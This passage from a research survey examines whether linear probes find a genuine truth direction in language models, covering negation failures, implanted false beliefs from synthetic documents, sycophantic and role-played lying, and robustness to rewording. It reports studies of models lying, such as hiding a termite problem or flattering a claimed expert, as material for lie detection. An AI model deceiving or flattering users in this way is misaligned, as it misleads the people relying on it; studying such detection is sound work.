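- Obvious errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

Truth probes trained on general knowledge unrelated to the implanted claims mostly classified those claims as true, except for the most obvious errors. For plausible claims, the direction therefore matched the content of the new documents.

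The exception could mean that consistency matters. An inverse cube law of gravity conflicts with much of what the model has learned about physics, while almost nothing else depends on a golfer's decision. But the model had probably also seen the correct law far more often than the correct report about the golfer, so frequency alone could explain the result. To separate these explanations, researchers would need false claims that contradict equally rare facts but conflict with different amounts of other knowledge.

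In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any direction that still distinguished the implanted falsehoods from true statements. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller model Llama 3.1 8B and also used 20 claims they had not implanted. They trained probes on all but one of these claims and tested them on the one left out. The probes still detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

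A model may therefore represent a claim as true along the usual direction while another direction still marks it as different. This difference does not necessarily indicate disbelief. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the researchers suspect that the probes used this. The probes also responded to features for hypothetical situations and for how typical a text is.

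Persuasive prompts affected the ordinary probes similarly, without changing the model's weights. But the prompted models often gave up the claim when another model argued against it, while models trained on the documents usually defended it. Models with similar readings on a truth probe can therefore behave very differently.

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) provide a better-controlled test of whether the direction follows the training text. They trained copies of the post-trained model Qwen3-32B on four sets of about 12,000 documents describing why people use AI chatbots. The sets covered the same tasks and settings but gave users different main motives: helping others, exploiting others, advancing their own legitimate goals or simply completing a task.

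Kumar and colleagues found the truth direction before any of this training, using statements about cities and Spanish translations and their negations. They then applied the same direction to all four models, so any change in the readings along it has to come from how the model represents the claims. *Believe It or Not* instead trained its main probes on the edited model, so the probes themselves could differ from ones trained on the original model.

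Each model represented the claims from its own documents as more true than those from the other three sets, and this held when the researchers negated the claims. The four sets gave conflicting accounts of users' main motive, so at most one could be right. In at least three of the four models, therefore, a direction found from ordinary facts ranked a false account of users above the other three, because the model had learned to predict text containing that account.

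## Is there one truth direction or several?

If a model learned truth as a single latent variable, one direction in its activations should separate true statements from false ones across topics, grammatical forms and tasks. If it instead learned many separate regularities, such as which cities go with which countries, a probe trained on one kind of statement should fail on others. Ravfogel's small models each learned only one kind of fact, so they cannot show which is the case. In larger models, the probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on number comparisons also worked on translations, but just adding "not" to a statement can make a probe fail.

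### Failures on negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment on a larger base model, LLaMA 30B, and then negated some of the test statements, for example changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They first tested probes trained only on affirmative statements about other topics. They then trained new probes on data that also included the affirmative versions of the test statements and negated statements from another topic. The table gives accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score about 50.

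| Layer (of 60) | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, wider training | Companies | Negated companies | Negated companies, wider training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 | 74.2 | 43.1 | 59.6 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 | 76.6 | 46.0 | 62.9 |
| 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 | 72.2 | 55.5 | 56.7 |

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned a feature that accompanies truth in the training statements but not in slightly different ones. The probes scored between 37% and 41% on negated facts, which suggests that they responded mostly to the claim inside the negation, such as the earth orbiting the sun. A probe that ignored "not" would give each negated fact the same label as the original statement and score about 18%. A probe for "true and contains no negation", one of the candidate features Levinstein and Herrmann list, would reject every negated statement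 and score about 50%.

CCS did no better when Levinstein and Herrmann applied it to pairs made up of a statement and its negation, with accuracy ranging from 50% to 57%. In the last layer, its average output was 0.97 for affirmative statements and 0.04 for negated ones, so it was detecting negation rather than truth. Normalisation should have prevented this, but it removes only differences in the average and spread of the activations. These probes were small neural networks, which can detect other differences, although Levinstein and Herrmann report similar results with other set-ups.

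### A general direction and one that flips

*Truth is Universal* explains the failure with two directions. In this account, an activation is approximately

**h** ≈ **μ** + *τ***g** + *τp***s**.

Here **μ** is the average activation for a set of statements on one topic, *τ* is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *p* is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction **g** points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements, while the polarity-sensitive direction **s** points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones.

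Suppose **μ** is zero, **g** = (1, 0) and **s** = (0, 2). The mean difference between true and false affirmative statements is (2, 4), which points along (1, 2). If equal numbers of negated statements are included, the contributions of **s** cancel and the mean difference points along (1, 0).

| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 2) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, true | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
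| Affirmative, false | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Negated, true | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Negated, false | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The probe trained only on affirmative statements classifies them perfectly and gets every negated statement wrong. In general, its direction is proportional to **g** + **s**, while a true negated statement lies at **g** − **s**, so the score is proportional to

(**g** + **s**)·(**g** − **s**) = |**g**|² − |**s**|².

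The same model can produce reversal, failure or success on negated statements, depending on the relative lengths of **s** and **g**. If **s** is longer, the probe labels true negated statements false and false ones true. If the two are equally long, it can't separate true negated statements from false ones. If **g** is longer, it classifies them correctly but with a smaller margin.

The product *τp* is +1 whenever the claim without "not" is correct. For example, it is +1 for "Paris is not in France", which is false but pairs a city with its country. The direction **s** may therefore represent this association, which Marks and Tegmark suggested that early layers detect. If so, **s** is not a second notion of truth, and the need for two dimensions is not evidence against a single truth variable.

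*Truth is Universal* estimated the two directions by least squares in the post-trained version of Llama 3 8B, using six topics, and tested them on a topic left out of training. The general direction had an AUROC close to 1 on both affirmative and negated statements, while the polarity-sensitive direction had one close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. Logistic regression trained on both kinds of statement separated true from false about as well as the general direction, so balanced training data was enough without a special probe. A similar pair of directions appeared in the base version of Llama 3 8B, so post-training is not needed to produce them.

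To look for further dimensions, the study averaged the activations of the true and false statements in each set and applied principal component analysis to the averages. The first two components accounted for over 60% of the variation in these averages, but only about 10% of the variation in the raw activations. Adding German translations and statements joined by "and" or "or" produced no further prominent component. After the study removed both directions from the activations, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but the new direction it found failed on other topics. The model therefore has features that indicate truth within one topic alongside the more general one, and the study claims only that the truth subspace is at least two-dimensional.

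The general direction also worked on some of the model's own lies. The study put the model in role-playing scenarios such as selling a house with a hidden termite problem. A classifier built on the general direction and trained only on simple factual statements correctly sorted 93.8% of 104 clearly truthful or untruthful replies. A mass-mean probe reached 90.5% and logistic regression 79%. Each scenario had one version with an incentive to lie and one without, so the classifiers may have responded partly to the wording of the scenario.

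### Model and layer

Bao and colleagues found that probes transferred better to negated statements in more capable models. They compared four kinds of probe (logistic regression, mass-mean, a support vector machine and a small neural network), and the choice made hardly any difference from the post-trained Llama-2-13B upwards. They therefore disputed the idea that weak probes caused the failures on negation, and concluded that the inconsistency lies more in the model than in the probe.

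Their results support this for the models they tested, which did not include LLaMA 30B. They also read each model at a single layer, where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. That layer was around a third to two fifths of the way through each model, while Levinstein and Herrmann used layers near the output.

The relative strength of the two truth directions depends heavily on the layer. To explain why their probe for city statements ranked negated ones backwards in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but not in the middle ones, Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation in each layer's activations lies along the general and polarity-sensitive directions. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 0.38 of this variation and the general direction for 0.1. At layer 12, each accounted for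 about 0.33, and by layer 16 the general direction accounted for more.

The formula predicts this, because a probe trained only on affirmative statements reverses on negated ones while **s** is longer than **g**, and generalises to them once **g** is longer. *Truth is Universal* studied layer 12 of a closely related model, where **s** and **g** are about equal in length and such a probe should separate true negated statements from false ones poorly. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional subspace as a stage in the model's processing rather than a lasting property of how it represents truth. This supports a single truth direction in the later layers, at least for simple facts.

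It does not explain the original failure in LLaMA 30B, where the probes read only layers 52, 56 and 60. LLaMA 30B may never have formed a strong general direction, or information about the next word may have dominated the layers nearest the output. The obvious check was to probe LLaMA 30B's middle layers, but nobody in this exchange did.

### Questions, calculations and instructions

A truth variable should apply to answers as well as statements. Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements and tested them on the base model Llama-3.1-8B with MMLU and TriviaQA questions. The probes did better than chance on both. On MMLU, they generally ranked answers better than probes trained on MMLU questions. Wrong examples earlier in the prompt had almost no effect, so the probes were responding to the final answer rather than the reliability of the surrounding text.

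They also sampled 20 answers to each TriviaQA question, and 55.3% of all the answers were correct. A probe classified 80.3% of the answers as true, and 64.1% of those were correct, compared with about 20% of the rest. The probe was trained on statements about topics such as animals and chemical symbols, so some of what it detected applies to quite different questions.

The probes even transferred to tasks where truth depends on a given text, distinguishing accurate from inaccurate summaries of news articles and right from wrong answers about a passage. The model may use the same representation of correctness whether the evidence comes from memory or from the prompt. Or the probes may detect something less specific, such as whether the end of a text fits what came before it.

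Transfer was much worse when a model had to compute an intermediate result. Poulis and colleagues found that probes were almost perfect on counting statements about two cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", which a model can check one city at a time. Performance dropped when the list had three cities, and lengthening it to five made little further difference. The truth direction accounted for 17% of the variation in layer 25 activations for simple city statements and 1.1% for the five-city statements.

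A probe trained on sums with a single operation had an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about cities, including negated and joined ones. "37 + 15 = 52" has little in common with "The city of Paris is in France" besides being correct, so this is some of the best evidence for a shared truth direction. The result appeared only in later layers, because the models separated correct from incorrect sums at a later layer than true from false facts.

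Asking the model to judge correctness helped truth probes transfer between different kinds of statement. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, the probe for simple sums reached 1.0 on the city statements. A probe for sums with two operations, which had transferred only weakly without instructions, reached 0.96 with several of them. Different wordings of the instruction gave similar directions, but these all differed from the direction for statements presented alone.

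When the prompt included the question but did not end with "Answer:", the direction stayed close to the one for plain statements. When a meaningless prefix such as "Green table running bright" replaced the question and "Answer:" was kept, the direction shifted less than with both and transfer did not improve. With both, the model is about to give a verdict, so a probe at that point may detect the upcoming "yes" or "no", which would naturally be the same for sums and cities. The improved transfer is therefore weaker evidence of a shared representation of truth than it appears.

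### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that models have truth directions at every level of generality, from ones that apply to everything to ones that apply to a single domain. Their main experiments used the post-trained model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They wrote or adapted statements of five kinds:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
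- empirical, such as "Water boils at 100°C at sea level"
- logical, such as a valid chain of "if" statements
- fictional, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- ethical, such as "I told the jury the correct information", where "true" means acceptable behaviour

Linear probes had an AUROC above 0.95 within each of the five domains and transferred well between them. A pure truth direction would not obviously cover statements about fiction or good conduct, because a statement about Frodo is false of the real world, and one about a jury describes good conduct whether or not anyone acted that way. A direction that works in all five domains may represent something closer to "correct or appropriate in context".

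Ying and colleagues then tested two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science and mathematics questions from MMLU, then repeated the questions with a user who claimed expertise, such as a PhD in mathematics, and suggested an answer. They counted a reply as a lie if the model switched from its original answer to the user's. For expectation-inverted lying, they prefaced true and false statements with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. They counted the true statements as lies because the user would expect falsehoods.

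Probes trained on the five kinds of truth almost completely failed on both, with an AUROC of about 0.55. Training on the expectation-inverted examples and testing on the five kinds of truth gave an AUROC of about 0.28. The labels in the expectation-inverted dataset are the reverse of literal truth, so a probe that learned literal truth from it would learn it with the sign reversed and score close to 0 on ordinary statements. Reversing the probe's ranking would raise its AUROC from 0.28 to 0.72, so it had picked up a good deal of literal truth. The 0.55 is harder to interpret. On inverted labels, a probe for literal truth should score near 0 and a probe for the honesty the user expects should score near 1, but the actual probes scored near neither.

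The sycophancy result also depends on how the experimenters define a lie. A mathematician's opinion is evidence about mathematics. If the model changed its answer because of that evidence, the new answer was not a lie, and a truth probe should not flag it. Ying and colleagues treat the first answer as the model's true belief, but a change of answer cannot distinguish flattery from deference to an expert.

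Base models represented sycophantic lies more like other falsehoods than chat models did. Probes trained on the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of Llama 70B and Llama 8B, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The Qwen models showed a similar difference. This suggests that prediction training produced a more unified representation of truth and that post-training partly divided it, although an AUROC of 0.74 is modest, so the representation was not fully unified in the base models either. Ying and colleagues suggest that the separation of sycophantic answers from other falsehoods may help to explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

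### Statements that are neither true nor false

A single truth direction also has to place statements that a model has no information about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested this with statements containing invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They ran the test on 16 base and post-trained models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings.

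Ordinary two-way probes often labelled invented statements true or false with confidence, even though they could abstain when the evidence was unclear. A probe trained to recognise three classes, "true", "false" and "neither", did much better and transferred better to other topics. The activations therefore contain a linearly readable signal for "neither" that is distinct from the midpoint between true and false.

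Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also claim that the models do not represent truth and falsehood as opposites. They trained one classifier to separate true statements from everything else and another to separate false statements from everything else. If the two classifiers' directions were exact opposites, their effective rank, a measure of how many independent directions they span, would be 1. It averaged 1.93, close to the 2 expected of perpendicular directions.

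However, the third class can produce this result by itself. Suppose true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, 3). With equal numbers in each class, the false and invented statements average (−0.5, 1.5), so the mean difference for "true against the rest" is (1.5, −1.5). The same calculation gives (−1.5, −1.5) for "false against the rest". These directions are perpendicular, even though true and false statements differ only along the first axis, because both classifiers also have to exclude the invented statements, which tilts both directions away from them.

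The third signal is therefore compatible with a single truth variable and a second variable for whether the model has any relevant knowledge. The signal may represent only that a name is unfamiliar. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that invented names are a stand-in for missing knowledge and that the signal needs testing on more natural examples.

### One representation or a combination?

Ying and colleagues' main evidence for a general truth direction is that a single probe trained on all their datasets did well on all of them. This shows that such a direction exists, but not that the model uses a common representation. Suppose a model represents the truth of facts along one axis, at (1, 0) for true and (−1, 0) for false, and honesty towards users along another, at (0, 1) for honest and (0, −1) for dishonest. A probe trained on either one gives every example of the other a score of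 zero, but a probe trained on both finds the direction (1, 1) and classifies everything correctly, even though the model represents the two separately.

Activations have thousands of dimensions, so a single probe can combine many unrelated directions. Ying and colleagues consider whether their general directions are superpositions of domain-specific ones. Their joint probe also classified the expectation-inverted statements, where a true sentence counts as a lie, so it cannot have been detecting only literal truth.

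A better test is to train the probe without one whole kind of statement and then apply it to that kind. The combination in the example would fail on a third domain with its own axis, while a shared representation would carry over. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, cited by Ying and colleagues, found that probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on new datasets, but probes trained on more than 40 transferred robustly. This favours some shared structure, although with so many training datasets, a new one is more likely to resemble something the probe has already seen.

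Researchers have also compared the angles between probes for different tasks, and some found them nearly perpendicular. Ying and colleagues show that ordinary angles can mislead. They propose weighting the comparison by Σ, the covariance of the test activations:

**w**₁ᵀΣ**w**₂ / √(**w**₁ᵀΣ**w**₁ · **w**₂ᵀΣ**w**₂).

If activations vary only along the first coordinate, the scores from the probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) differ by the same constant for every statement. The probes' ordinary cosine is −0.8, but their weighted cosine is 1. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is not surprising, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Nearly perpendicular probes are therefore poor evidence for separate notions of truth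 unless they also fail to transfer.

Researchers have also steered models along general directions to test whether the output depends on them. Ying and colleagues steered Llama 8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the ratio of the probability of the right answer to that of a wrong answer of the same type. Domain-specific directions raised this ratio by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%. Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be useful for monitoring a model but not for changing its behaviour. However, their general direction also had to cover sycophancy, and the direction for sycophancy alone lowered the ratio even more. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad steered along a direction obtained with the method of *Truth is Universal*, which has to cover only affirmative and negated facts. This changed the probability of correct endings relative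 to random words almost as much as their own three-class probe did (0.41 against 0.44 standard deviations), and more than the plain mean difference did (0.16).

The evidence for a shared representation is therefore strongest for plain factual claims. Directions found on some of these claims also work on new topics and negated statements, and a direction found on simple sums works on geography, without any training on the new material. For sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying, the general direction appears only when the training data include those kinds of lying. A combination of separate representations would also produce that result.

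## Do the probes track truth or something that usually accompanies it?

If one direction separates true from false statements about cities, translations and sums, the true statements must share some property that the model represents. That property could be truth or something that usually accompanies it. "The city of Paris is in France" is true, but it also resembles many sentences in the training text, concerns a famous city, is easy to recall, and is something almost everyone believes. Marks and Tegmark showed that the probability of the text alone cannot explain their results, but this does not rule out other such properties.

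To find out which property a probe detects, researchers need statements in which that property and truth come apart:

| Property | Test | If the probe detects truth | If it detects the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to training text | Reword statements without changing their meaning | True statements still score higher | The difference shrinks as the wording becomes stranger |
| Familiarity of the subject | Compare truths about obscure subjects with falsehoods about famous ones | The truths score higher | The falsehoods score higher |
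| Ease of recall | Compare right answers with errors that the model recalls just as readily | The right answers score higher | The scores are similar |
| Common belief | Score misconceptions and truths that most people reject | The misconceptions score lower | The misconceptions score higher |

These predictions assume that the model has the relevant information and recognises the statement. Otherwise, even a genuine truth direction would fail the tests.

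### Rewording statements

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested how well probes separate true from false statements as the wording becomes less like the training text. They measured this by a statement's perplexity, which for tokens *u*₁ to *u*ₙ is

exp[−(1/*n*) Σ log *P*(*u*ᵢ | *u*₁, …, *u*ᵢ₋₁)].

Here *P* is the probability the model gives each token after reading the earlier ones. If three tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. For the OLMo models, whose training text is public, a statement's perplexity correlated strongly with how often its phrases occurred in that text.

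The study covered ten models from the OLMo, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Most were post-trained, but one was the base version of OLMo 7B. The statements came from Azaria and Mitchell's true and false sentences, MMLU, TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, a set of questions that often require some reasoning. Haller and colleagues altered them in four ways:

- adding typos or stray punctuation, in increasing amounts
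- rearranging the words like the speech of Yoda in *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have")
- translating them into French or Spanish by machine
- negating them, which reverses their truth but should not make them harder to judge

They trained new probes on each altered version, so they did not test whether an existing probe transfers. They used a linear probe and a small neural network like Azaria and Mitchell's, and also had the model judge each statement after six worked examples.

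On Azaria and Mitchell's sentences in their original wording, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 for the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B. AUROC fell as perplexity rose, with a standardised slope of −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the neural network and −0.64 for the model's own judgements. The neural network's AUROC also fell with rising perplexity on the other datasets, most steeply on MMLU. It was higher when only the MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form were kept, but it fell just as steeply.

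Haller and colleagues conclude that models rely on superficial resemblance to their training data to judge whether a statement is true. Two of their results do not fit this conclusion well. Translation lowered the AUROC considerably without raising perplexity, so something other than unexpected wording must have caused the drop. And MMLU topics with higher initial perplexity were not more fragile. Electrical engineering was less fragile than American history, although its questions were less like the training text. The history questions also tended to be longer, which may have made them more vulnerable to alteration.

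Negation hardly changed the perplexity or the neural network's AUROC. Haller and colleagues infer that the failure that Levinstein and Herrmann reported on negated statements came from the trained probe, not the model's representations. But a probe trained only on negated statements can do well without detecting truth, because it could learn that negated statements containing a familiar pairing, such as Paris and France, are false. The result shows that the activations still contain useful information after negation, but not that a single direction represents truth with and without "not".

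### A near-perfect probe that failed on paraphrases

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports a much sharper drop. The study used five models, listed by their base versions' names: Pythia-1.4B, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Zolfaghari trained two versions of each, one on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and the other on plausible wrong answers. Linear probes distinguished the two versions' activations with an AUROC of 0.9997 for Pythia and 1.000 for the others.

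Zolfaghari then applied these directions to 106 held-out questions, reworded by replacing words, changing the sentence structure, or translating them into another language and back. The AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 for every model and every kind of rewording. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends heavily on the phrasing of the original questions.

But these probes could succeed by recognising which version of the model had produced the activations, without separating true from false statements within one model. In a control experiment, Zolfaghari trained two versions on random data unrelated to honesty, and probes distinguished their activations with an AUROC of about 0.99 to 1.00. Before any further training, when both sets of activations came from the same model, the AUROC for honest against dishonest examples was only 0.72 to 0.84.

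The probes also transferred almost perfectly from TruthfulQA to MMLU in four of the five models. It would be odd for a direction to work on different questions about different subjects but fail on rewordings of the original questions. One possible reason is that the model versions used in the paraphrase test may have had different training settings, because Zolfaghari lost the original computing environment. A direction that partly identified one pair of model versions could fail on another pair whatever the wording. The drop is therefore weak evidence about ordinary truth probes, and Zolfaghari does not claim that the experiment tests whether models track truth.

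### Changing the style, the subject or the dataset

When a probe fails on a new dataset, the style, the subject and the way the wrong answers were written may all have changed at once. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, varied these separately. They paired each of 500 medical exam questions from the MedQA dataset with its correct answer and with a wrong one. Another language model then rewrote every pair in four styles: a textbook, a patient's account, a doctor's abbreviated notes and casual online writing.

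Linear probes trained on the textbook versions in four post-trained models with 2 to 8 billion parameters had an average AUROC of 0.775 on new questions in the same style, a much weaker signal than for simple facts. The table shows the average fall in AUROC after each change.

| Change | Fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| New medical specialties | 0.03 |
| New style, same dataset | 0.10 |
| Medical questions from MMLU | 0.12 |
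| Questions from MedMCQA, an Indian exam dataset | 0.21 |

Changing the style lowered the probe's score from 0.775 to 0.68, which removed about a third of its margin over guessing. This supports a weaker description than the one given by Mishra and colleagues, who call the direction largely robust to style. The drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.160, depending on how they chose the layer. At the upper end, changing the style lowered the score more than switching to MMLU did.

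Their results are still hard to explain if the probe detects only resemblance to familiar text. The clinical notes and casual versions had six to seven times the perplexity of the original questions, yet the probe retained most of its ability to rank the answers. Its performance fell more on the styles with higher perplexity, so unexpected wording did matter. In the two larger models, the probe also worked on 84 questions written by real patients, with AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.70. In the two smaller ones, it reached only 0.54 and 0.61.

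Changing the dataset lowered performance more. On MedMCQA, the AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.60, close to guessing. Rewriting 100 of its questions in MedQA's format barely changed the AUROC, from 0.561 to 0.559. By elimination, Mishra and colleagues suspect the cause is how the exam writers constructed the wrong answers. The probe may have partly learned to recognise the kind of wrong answer that appears in MedQA, which is neither truth nor familiarity.

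Mishra and colleagues also inspected the probe's most confident errors and found that it systematically labeled correct sentences as incorrect when they contained an explicit negation. They did not measure the size of this effect in a controlled comparison, but it resembles the failures that occur when affirmative statements dominate a probe's training data.

The study's probes may have detected the model's upcoming verdict rather than truth. Every prompt asked whether the answer was medically correct and requested "Yes" or "No", and the probes read the model's internal state just before it replied. In the two larger models, the probability of "Yes" ranked the answers about as well as the probes did. The probes may therefore have been robust to style because the verdicts were.

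### Fragile knowledge or a mistaken probe?

A probe's AUROC can fall on reworded statements even if the probe tracks truth. A model may have learned that Paris is in France but fail to recognise the fact in a misspelled or rearranged sentence, and its activations would then contain no information about whether the sentence is true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad make a similar point about ordinary statements. Statements are labelled true or false regardless of what the model has learned, so a probe may appear to fail on a statement about Bissau only because the model never encountered the city in training.

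When a probe fails on altered statements, researchers can narrow down the cause by training a new probe on those statements and asking the model about them. If the new probe succeeds, the activations still contained the information, and the old probe had learned a direction that did not carry over. If the new probe fails and the model also answers badly, the model's knowledge is probably fragile.

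By this standard, much of the drop in performance when medical questions changed style came from the probe. Training on a mixture of the four styles raised the AUROC on the three non-textbook styles by an average of 0.061. The decline that Haller and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B looks more like fragile knowledge, because new probes and the model's own judgements both got worse. Severe typos may also remove information that any reader would need, such as which city a statement is about.

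Their results for larger models fit this explanation less well. As the Llama models grew, their own judgements became slightly more robust to rewording, while the neural network probe became much less robust, with a slope of −1.53 in the 70B model. If that model's knowledge had been fragile, rewording should have degraded its judgements too. The probe may have failed because it read only the last token at a single layer. It was also trained on activations with more dimensions than those of the smaller models, which makes it easier to fit accidental features of the training examples.

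The reply therefore explains only some of the failures. It also needs an independent check of what the model knows, since otherwise any failed probe could count as evidence of missing knowledge. Haller and colleagues checked that Llama could answer the original MMLU questions, but the reply requires checking whether it could answer each altered one.

### Familiar subjects

A probe could also score statements higher when their subjects appear often in the training text. The design of several experiments rules out the simplest version of this explanation. In the medical study, every question appeared once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one, so a probe that detected only the familiarity of the disease would have an AUROC of 0.5. Mishra and colleagues found that probes did at least as well on rare diseases as on common ones in all 16 combinations of model and question style. For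 patient-style questions in Qwen 2.5 7B, the AUROC was 0.880 for rare diseases and 0.748 for common ones. The study identified rare diseases by keywords, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Mishra and colleagues suggest that distinctive medical terms may make right and wrong answers easier to separate.

In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) nevertheless argue that familiarity determines how stable a model's representation of truth is. They used the same 16 base and post-trained models and the same true, false and invented statements as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, and added statements from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". A model's training data probably contain many mentions of Bikini Bottom but none of the invented city of Norminsk.

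Dies and colleagues first trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. They then relabelled one other group as true, retrained the probe on the same activations, and counted how many of its classifications changed. As a control, they relabelled random vectors with the same average and spread as real activations. The table gives the percentage of changed classifications.

| Group relabelled as true | Cities | Medicines | Word definitions |
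|---|---|---|---|
| Statements with invented names | 4.8 | 12.2 | 40.6 |
| Statements from fiction | 1.1 | 1.3 | 8.2 |
| Random vectors | 2.8 | 4.2 | 7.3 |

Relabelling invented statements changed far more verdicts than relabelling statements from fiction. Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity. In their view, models represent familiar fiction as a separate cluster, while unfamiliar statements lie close to the boundary between true and false.

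The number of relabelled statements may account for part of the effect. All three domains had more invented statements than fictional ones. The dataset of word definitions contains about 3,500 invented statements and about 2,500 true ones, so after relabelling, most of its "true" statements were invented. The number of statements cannot explain the whole pattern, since invented statements about cities outnumbered those about medicines but changed fewer verdicts.

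Dies and colleagues found that activations for invented statements lie closer to those for true statements (0.33 to 0.58 by their measure) than activations for familiar fiction do (1.30 to 2.28). This also counts against the idea that models mainly represent familiarity, which would put the fiction closer. The models therefore distinguish Bikini Bottom from real places even though both are familiar. The test does not show that they do so along a truth direction, because fiction also differs from factual statements in the names it uses and the kind of text where it appears.

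The experiment changes which statements the experimenter labels true, but not the model's activations. It shows how close different kinds of statement lie to the boundary, but it cannot show that a model's representation of a particular fact is unstable.

### Errors that the model recalls

A more serious possibility is that the probes track ease of recall rather than truth, because a model may reach a wrong answer in much the same way as a right one. For example, Chicago appears often in text about Barack Obama. This association can help a model complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" correctly, but it can also lead the model to give Chicago as his birthplace, when he was born in Honolulu. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* separates such errors from guesses about people or things the model knows little about.

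The study used 12,293 questions with Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, listed under the names of their base versions. To classify each wrong answer, the researchers blocked attention to the subject of the question and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They counted an error as associated with the subject if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 other errors.

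The researchers then trained probes to distinguish correct answers from one kind of error at a time. They compared the probes with two simpler scores, the probability of the answer and the number of people who view the subject's Wikipedia page each month. The table gives the AUROC.

| Source of the score | Llama, associated errors | Llama, other errors | Mistral, associated errors | Mistral, other errors |
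|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Activation at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Page views separated correct answers from ordinary errors almost as well as Llama's activations did, even though they contain no information about whether a particular answer is right. A high AUROC on ordinary errors can therefore largely reflect how well a model has learned the subject. When the errors also came from strong associations, page views were useless and the probes lost most of their advantage.

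The last-token probe still reached 0.69 for Llama and 0.63 for Mistral, where the simpler scores did no better than guessing. Some information about correctness therefore remained after the comparison had largely removed ease of recall. The paper's claim that internal states *mainly* reflect recall fits these numbers better than a claim that they contain nothing about truth.

The researchers also trained Llama to refuse questions that had led to errors unconnected with the subject, while still answering the ones it got right. It then refused 82% of new questions that had led to unconnected errors. But it refused questions that had led to errors associated with the subject (28%) no more often than questions it had answered correctly (29.5%). Training it to refuse questions with associated errors instead raised its refusal rate for new questions of that kind only to 33%.

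These results apply less directly to probes on complete statements. The study examined the model at the subject and at the end of the prompt, before it had written an answer, when a probe can detect only whether the model is likely to be right. A model might still represent "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" as false when it reads the whole sentence, and the study did not have the models judge their own answers.

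The distinction matters because the model may have learned some associated errors as facts. If the model would also endorse such an error when asked, a probe that correctly reads what the model represents as true should accept it. To show that a probe detects recall instead, researchers would need errors that the model recalls easily but rejects when it reads the complete statement.

### True or widely believed?

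Common belief is the hardest property to separate from truth, and it is central to whether prediction training teaches a model more than what people write. The usual training statements cannot separate the two. Suppose a probe's score is

*s* = *at* + *bc*,

where *t* is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *c* is +1 for a statement that most people accept and −1 for one they reject. For ordinary facts *t* and *c* are equal, so the score is (*a* + *b*)*t*. A probe that detects only truth (*a* = 1, *b* = 0) then gives exactly the same scores as one that detects only common belief (*a* = 0, *b* = 1). They differ when truth and belief do:

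| Example | *t* | *c* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | *a* + *b* |
| Paris is in China | −1 | −1 | −*a* − *b* |
| The Great Wall is visible from the Moon | −1 | +1 | *b* − *a* |
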